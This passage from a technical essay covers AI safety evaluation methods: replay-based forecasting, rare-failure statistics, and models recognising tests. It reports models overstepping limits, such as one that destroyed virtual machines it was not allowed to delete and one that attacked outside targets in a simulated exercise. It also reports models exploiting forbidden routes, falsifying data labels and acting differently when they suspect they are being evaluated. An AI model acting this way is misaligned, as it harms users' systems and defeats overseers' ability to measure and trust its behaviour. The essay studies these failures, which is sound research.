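r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)],

where r(5.4) is the real rate. In the first bracket, the model and the software are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, and what differs is the replay and the real product.

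The largest errors came mainly from the software, although Williams and colleagues had expected the change in conversations to matter more. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The copy must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Calculator hacking depends on having a browser to misuse, so it isn't surprising that small differences in the set-up affected it. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the trouble came from generating replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, which they say they have since fixed.

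The two errors can also cancel. If new conversations double a rate but the copy of ChatGPT halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by coincidence. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that either part of the method works.

By July 2026, the simulation seemed to have improved. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now forecasts a change by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so that any bias the two share cancels out. But it had changed the method so much since the GPT-5.5 system card that it couldn't fairly check that card's forecasts against what happened. OpenAI has promised to prioritise such checks, which are what distinguish the method from other tests.

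### One model, three test distributions

The system card for GPT-5.6 also shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on its inputs. OpenAI tested the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Challenging Prompts, replayed ChatGPT conversations and replayed coding work by its staff.

On Challenging Prompts, the failure rate for sexual content fell slightly from GPT-5.5's 5.6% to 5.2%, and the rate for gore rose from 20.0% to 29.2%. But in the replayed chats, sexual content increased by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%. These were the only significant changes in disallowed content. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and didn't adjust it for the number of categories, so about one category in ten would cross it by chance.

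In the replayed chats, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty roughly 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented unfinished work roughly 30% less often. On staff coding tasks, however, it more often took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, it couldn't find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff, so the coding replay seems to have been accurate. Someone who looked only at the chats would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was somewhat better behaved than GPT-5.5.

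OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the coding test with the next model. On 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for behaviour of that severity or worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This difference is too large to be chance, but Astra searched for passwords and access keys more often than Sol did. The sample contains only tasks in which the model used a tool and OpenAI could recover the files as they were at the time. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from outside customers' work, and treats the result as evidence about risks inside the company.

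### Old public chats instead of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private logs. To see how well an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues replaced the logs with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The conversations are old and mostly short. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

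Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are good enough to show roughly which failures are common, but not to choose confidently between two similar models.

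Sheahan and Carroll studied this more closely with five OpenAI models and 19 categories. On WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the behavior didn't exist when people wrote the messages. Old messages can therefore reveal new failures, if the messages give the model an opportunity to fail in that way. Within each category, the models' ranking by WildChat rate had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking by real rate.

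Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories of misbehaviour as closely tied to agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps: fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work, promising background work and calculator hacking. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, since 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But the weakness matters because the four most common of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations were all among these six.

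Outsiders are also handicapped because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Why ordinary chats and staged scenarios agree

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They took 10,000 of its prompts, collected replies from 15 models by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, since companies differ on what counts as misaligned.

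Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing serious failures. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising because Petri's conversations are long, artificial and deliberately provocative, while WildChat's are short and mostly harmless.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The first is that models have a general tendency to behave well or badly, which shows in everyday chats as well as in dangerous situations. If so, an evaluator could learn about serious risks from ordinary inputs that are easy to collect. The second is that common faults largely determine Petri's overall score. A model can lose marks in a Petri scenario by making something up, following an instruction badly or refusing without reason, and these faults also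 appear in ordinary chats.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose model A commits an ordinary fault in 10% of scenarios and a grave one in 1%, while model B's rates are 20% and 0.1%. If the score counts every fault equally, A fails in 11% of scenarios and B in 20.1%. A looks much safer, although its grave failures are ten times as common. A ranking from WildChat would probably also put A first, and the agreement would give no information about grave failures.

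The two sets of scores might also agree because the models differ in age. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in both sets. If newer models do better on nearly every test, any two tests will rank a mix of old and new models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove this effect. To test the second explanation, someone could rank the models by Petri's most serious failures alone and check whether that ranking still agrees with the one from WildChat.

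The comparison itself raises smaller doubts. Sheahan and Carroll had to guess the names of some models on the Petri chart from their release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Changing the judge to o3 left the order of the 15 models almost the same, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't settle whether the judge is biased.

### What past users could not have asked

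The people in a replayed conversation were talking to an older model, so they asked for things that model could do. If a new model is the first that can send email, no past conversation will contain a request to send one. Such requests have no weight in Q, so the forecast wouldn't change if the new model mishandled them. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their good results across the GPT-5 series, where each model differed modestly from the last, as evidence about forecasts after a sudden jump in abilities.

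News events, school terms and new connections to other software also change what people ask. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from two weeks in March. Sampling only the most recent traffic would reduce such differences but not remove them. The largest changes in failure rates tended to come with a new model rather than during the life of an old one.

The replay also covers only one reply. Everything before it is fixed, including the older model's replies, so the new model can't influence the earlier turns. Like the imitation learner tested on the expert's states, it never gets inputs affected by its own mistakes. Extra turns added little in preliminary experiments, but some failures probably build up slowly. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence in 10.6 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 32.1. A habit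 of drawing users in over many replies would make the forecast too low, though an inaccurate copy of ChatGPT could do the same.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Instead, another language model simulates the tools' results, with help from a copy of the original files. This works best when the new agent does roughly what the old one did, because the record provides less evidence about what would have happened next as the new agent's actions diverge from it.

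## What a clean result shows when failures are rare

Even a sample that matches real use exactly can be too small to catch a rare failure. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their replays. Most public safety benchmarks are far smaller than those replays, with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on each test input with probability p, and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

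(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, or one failure in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is well within that bound and would pass the test 59% of the time. Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability.

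| True failure rate | Clean on 520 inputs | Clean on 2,100 | Clean on 10,000 | Inputs needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A clean result on it is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost no evidence against 1 in 10,000.

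The bound applies to the test distribution, so it doesn't limit the failure rate in real use if the model behaves differently outside the test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a 400-trial audit that allows some failures, and a system whose true failure rate of 6% is above the limit. The system passes 0.2% of the time if it can't recognise the audit, but 74% of the time if it always recognises the audit and fails 60% less often during it.

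### When prompts come in families

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a smaller number of templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it is more likely to refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they are worth about 153. If ρ were 1, every family would count as a single prompt.

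With an effective sample size of 274, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate. Kaur warns that this is only rough, because the design effect corrects the variance, not the probability of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial model is better because it lets each family have its own failure rate. For 52 families of ten prompts each, it gives a bound of about 0.82%, compared with 0.57% if the prompts were independent.

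An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because the results are all the same. The estimate has to come from a test on which this model, or a similar one, sometimes failed.

### What a clean sheet does to the odds

The upper bound doesn't tell an evaluator how likely it is that the model is unsafe. That also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose the model is either a worse one that fails at rate p or a safer one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability for the worse model divided by its probability for the safer one. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the model is the worse one. The ratios are

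no failures: [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

exactly one failure: 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For a test of 520 independent inputs, they come to:

| Worse model's failure rate | No failures multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If an evaluator starts out thinking the tested model is equally likely to be either of the two, and the worse model's failure rate is 0.1%, a clean result lowers the probability that the tested model is the worse one from 50% to 44%, and one failure raises it to 61%. As failures get rarer, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them.

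Kaur shows that a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when p is about ln 2/n, or 0.13% for 520 inputs. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate and weaker evidence below it. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing benchmarks, since at a rate of 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate a single failure also favours the safer model, because the worse model would average 5.2 failures in 520 trials and the safer one 2.6. As Kaur also notes, one failure counts against the model only when p is below about 0.27%. Only between 0.13% and 0.27%, therefore, does a single failure count against the model and a clean result outweigh it.

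How much evidence an evaluator should require depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose the two models are equally likely at the start, and releasing the worse one would be a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. The evaluator should then require a clean result that divides the odds of having the worse model by 100. This takes 915 inputs if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Within that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

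Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper bound on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

An evaluator who can't run more trials can look for a test that separates the two kinds of model better. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure produces a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Each independent attempt that produces no failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

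(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Kaur measures discrimination with κ, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio without its minus sign. A κ of 1 means that one unsuccessful attempt halves the odds.

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, and κ is 3.17. Now suppose unsafe models fail 0.1% of the prompts in a benchmark and acceptable models fail 0.05%. A model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

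A second red team also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones, so its κ is only 0.58. If it failed in five independent attempts, the odds that the model is unsafe would fall by a factor of 7.6, less than after one failed attempt by the first team. Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, so that rate can't distinguish them.

An evaluator can measure q₁ by trying the procedure on a model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, but even an upper bound on q₀ gives a lower bound on κ.

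### Sampling where the failures are

If evaluators know which inputs are risky, they can test more of those and correct for it afterwards. In stratified sampling, they divide the inputs into groups, called strata, and decide how many to draw from each. Importance weighting is the more general method. The evaluator draws n inputs from any distribution Q that covers all the failures and calculates

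estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

This applies the P(x)/Q(x) weights from the covariate-shift identity to a sample. The evaluator usually replaces h(xᵢ) with 1 if the model failed on xᵢ and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose that 0.1% of real traffic is risky and that the model fails on 1% of it. In 10,000 ordinary inputs, about ten will be risky, and the expected number of failures among them is 0.1. The evaluator will see none about nine times in ten. If all 10,000 inputs come from the risky stratum, the expected number is 100. Each of these inputs is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then

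(1/10,000) × 100 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would take 10 million inputs to match this precision.

The calculation depends on knowing the stratum's true share of traffic. If the share is 0.3% rather than 0.1%, the true rate is three times the estimate. Estimating the share takes a large sample of real traffic, but the evaluator only has to classify the inputs, not run the new model on them. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten risky inputs, give or take three, while a sample of a million would give an estimate within about 3% of the share's true value.

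The estimate also leaves out failures outside the risky stratum. If the model fails on 1 in 50,000 ordinary inputs, these add twice as many failures as the risky stratum does. A separate test of 10,000 ordinary inputs would probably find no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate for ordinary traffic. That bound is 30 times the risky stratum's contribution to the overall failure rate. Targeted sampling is therefore a good way to measure a known risk, but it does little to bound an unknown one.

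### Estimates that are right only on average

Now suppose the evaluator draws 9,000 inputs from the risky stratum and 1,000 ordinary inputs from outside it, and that the model also fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs. The true overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. Ordinary inputs are a tenth as common in this test as in real use, so each failure among them has a weight of about 10.

In 99 tests out of 100, the evaluator will see no failures outside the risky stratum, and the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single failure with a weight of 10 will raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, 50 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual estimate is wrong.

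Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of this noise. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the sample that fails. χ² is the chi-squared divergence again, here measuring how far the mix of failures in the sample differs from the mix in real use. The first term is large when failures are scarce in the sample, and the second when Q gives some of them too little weight. In the example, r is 0.9% and χ² is about 2,250, so the standard error is five times the true rate. For 10,000 ordinary inputs it would be 2.2 times the true rate. Concentrating on the risky stratum has made the overall estimate worse.

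The 99 tests that miss the other failures give no sign of trouble, because the failures they find all have small, nearly equal weights. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights in a sample can't show that the sample covers failures nobody has seen.

### Rare answers to a single request

Evaluators can also apply importance weights to a model's responses to estimate how often it answers one request harmfully. Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and sample responses from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 samples from the original model. They found 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

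These weights can be extreme for long answers, since a ratio of 1.05 on each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can mix the two models, or generate the start of the answer with the altered model and the rest with the original.

Their smallest estimates are hard to check. They estimate a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 answers one of the requests harmfully, but 10,000 ordinary samples with no harmful answers show only that the chance is below about 3 in 10,000.

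Yang and colleagues retrain the model to make the failure more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested this on two small models and more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. The events were simpler than harmful behaviour, and one group was defined by whether particular tokens appeared. For events in that group with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. After training, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

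Retraining requires a signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If the signal doesn't rise for one kind of failure, the retrained model may rarely fail that way, and the estimate will be too low.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model instead of an altered one. They pause it partway through a batch of answers, copy the answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the rest. Suppose five of 100 unfinished answers seem to be heading that way. The evaluator could replace those five with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.001, and keep 50 of the other 95, each with a weight of 0.019. The two groups still have total weights of 0.05 and 0.95, so the final estimate is right on average however the evaluator groups the answers. A good grouping makes the estimate more precise,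 and the researchers use the model's internal activations to choose one. They can also reuse the same answers if the definition of a failure changes.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another kind of search, which makes a series of local changes to an answer. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

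### Rare outputs over many inputs

Wu and Hilton studied cases where the input varies at random and the model always picks its most likely next token. They ran small models with one, two or four layers on eight artificial input distributions, such as random Spanish tokens. For each model and distribution, they measured the probabilities of output tokens with 4.3 billion samples, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

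They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output and weights them by P(x)/Q(x). Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extends it to values that the sample didn't contain. The better version of activation extrapolation, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to turn n real activations into n² artificial ones. This assumes the parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

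Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can easily estimate the code's probability if we treat the codes as random.

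In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because the search found nothing. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

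Parulekar and Liu propose a method that starts with ordinary activations and moves them in stages towards ones that would produce the rare output. Their method was the best or nearly the best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a catastrophe is rare enough to accept might therefore reasonably prefer QLD.

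*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that uses no samples. So far it works for simple, untrained networks with random weights, which are very different from the network behind a chatbot.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A deployed model may receive thousands of times as many queries as its developers tested. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces a harmful answer) among all those queries, using a small test in which the model may never have failed. An ordinary test records a refusal only as a success. If evaluators also know that the chance of a harmful answer was 1 in 10,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another, they can see how fast the highest values rise as the number of queries grows.

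Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest probability p among n queries roughly follows

−log(−log p) = A + B log n.

Jones and colleagues estimate A and B from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the formula predicts a highest probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷ among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, among 100,000.

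They tested this with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, rather than of harmful answers in general, to save compute.

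The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and a low forecast gives false reassurance.

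In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword for the substance. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Sampling full answers takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues later developed a form of importance sampling that measures harmful answers directly with less.

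All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the highest probabilities in the test already show the pattern that rarer queries will follow. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries would miss that phrase 98% of the time, and the ten highest probabilities would then give no sign of it.

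## When a model can tell test inputs from real ones

Reweighting and targeted sampling work only if a model responds to a request in a test as it would to the same request from a real user. If it recognises the test and behaves differently, even a perfect sample of requests gives the wrong failure rate.

Suppose a test contains exactly the same mix of requests as real use. The model fails on 2% of requests that it takes to be real and on 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99% of test runs as tests, and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Then

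M(Q) = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

M(P) = 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%.

The real failure rate is 16 times the measured rate of 0.12% because h(x), the chance of failure on a given request, differs between the test and real use. Weighting each result by P(x)/Q(x) doesn't correct this, because the requests already have the right frequencies and every weight is 1. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.12% more precise.

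We could instead count the clues that reveal a test as part of the input. Then h is a single function again, but inputs with those clues never occur in real use, so the two distributions don't overlap and no weighting can turn one into the other. Evaluators therefore have to remove the clues or measure how much they change the model's behaviour.

### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, on replays of such conversations and on six groups of traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 did the judging, using three measures:

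- **Detection:** a copy reads the whole conversation and classifies it as real use or a test. This measures whether the model can tell the difference when somebody asks.
- **Spoken awareness:** a copy reads the model's private reasoning and checks whether the model wrote that it was in an alignment test.
- **Metagaming:** a copy checks the reasoning for thoughts about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the work. A model can wonder whether a hidden check will catch a shortcut without deciding that it is in a test.

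| Source | Classified as a test | Spoken awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
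| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a maths competition is harmless in itself, and GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about grading while solving the AIME problems.

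The 26.8% rate for scheming tests, which give a model the chance to deceive or sabotage, depends heavily on how many runs came from each dataset. One dataset, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. Eight of the other 14 had no spoken awareness. Weighting all 15 datasets equally would give an average of about 4.5%.

On every measure, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. In this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, and such replays should be easier to make convincing than replays with a new model. But when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7 replies per 100,000, close to the 2.2 that Williams and colleagues later measured in real use.

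### How awareness grows in training

A model that can recognise a test may still behave as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had monitors read the model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced its decisions. The average rating was 72.7 on reward-hacking tests, 50.5 on scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations. However, the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determine what it does.

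*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces where this reasoning comes from. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They studied a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During this stage, spoken awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased on ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming increased even in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

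The increase in awareness depended on whether the model had a reason to underperform. In one test, awareness grew during training when the instructions said that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would block it.

Schoen and others had earlier found that o3's awareness of being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved, but models that are more aware don't always behave better. Between the end of abilities training and o3's release, metagaming on the underperformance test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model may conclude that someone is grading it and still guess wrongly what the grader wants.

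### Turning awareness down

To measure the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested, an experimenter has to change that awareness while keeping the test the same. Anthropic does this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations or subtracting one from them. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found some of these vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by contrasting texts that described a scenario as real with texts that described it as fiction. Steering with them reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test.

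Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that suppressing awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse and to obey harmful instructions from a developer. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports the same main result. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

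An ordinary test would therefore have understated Mythos Preview's willingness to help with misuse but measured its deception roughly correctly. No single correction factor would work for every behaviour or every model. *Evaluation Awareness* also reports that, across six steering conditions, more awareness generally went with more misbehaviour. Some of that increase may be a side effect of steering, which can change other things besides awareness.

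The size of the effect also seems to vary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voices awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. But Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

### Misbehaving because nothing seems real

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates the model's internal activations into plain language. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model internally treated the situation as a fake set up to see whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In others, it behaved well while internally representing the exchange as a test.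 One of these was a simulated friendship lasting many months, in which the model kept directing a dependent user towards a therapist and other people. The tool's descriptions included "a reward-model scoring example", though nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading.

UK AISI met the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity tests in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it.

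If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much the model's reasoning about whether a target is fake affects its actions. It also notes that in past security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. A model that does harm only when it believes its environment is simulated is still dangerous if it makes this mistake.

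Anthropic tests what its models do after something convinces them they are in a simulation. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to cause harm in these scenarios than Mythos 5. These tests induce the belief instead of suppressing it. If a model is careful whether or not it believes it is in a simulation, evaluators have less reason to worry about which it believes.

### Good results from a suspicious model

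Astra's results show that low failure rates can be hard to interpret. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up is easy to recognise as a test, and that in at least half the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

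The objection weakens the result, but awareness alone can't explain the difference between the models. OpenAI found that Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. Sol's suspicion didn't stop it from attacking. OpenAI tries to separate harmless suspicion from what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines the result's meaning. A monitor has to infer this from the model's reasoning, so it can't establish what the model would have done without the suspicion.

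Apollo Research was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

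OpenAI could examine the problem more directly in its replays of staff coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra showed this awareness in about 5,200 runs and received 34 serious flags in total. If another 34 of the aware runs would have gone seriously wrong without the awareness, Astra's true rate would be double the measured one, and its advantage over Sol would nearly disappear.

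OpenAI checked this by keeping only the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at the main severity level, compared with 53% fewer over all the tasks. Its advantage therefore isn't explained by the models saying they might be in a test. It might still be explained by awareness they didn't express, and the check leaves out every task where either model mentioned a test.

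### Simulated tools that pass for real

When OpenAI replays an agent's session, a language model simulates the tools. Its replies have to be consistent with the earlier part of the session, because the agent could tell it is being tested if a file changes for no reason between two readings.

Williams and colleagues tested such a simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, and gave it up to four kinds of help:

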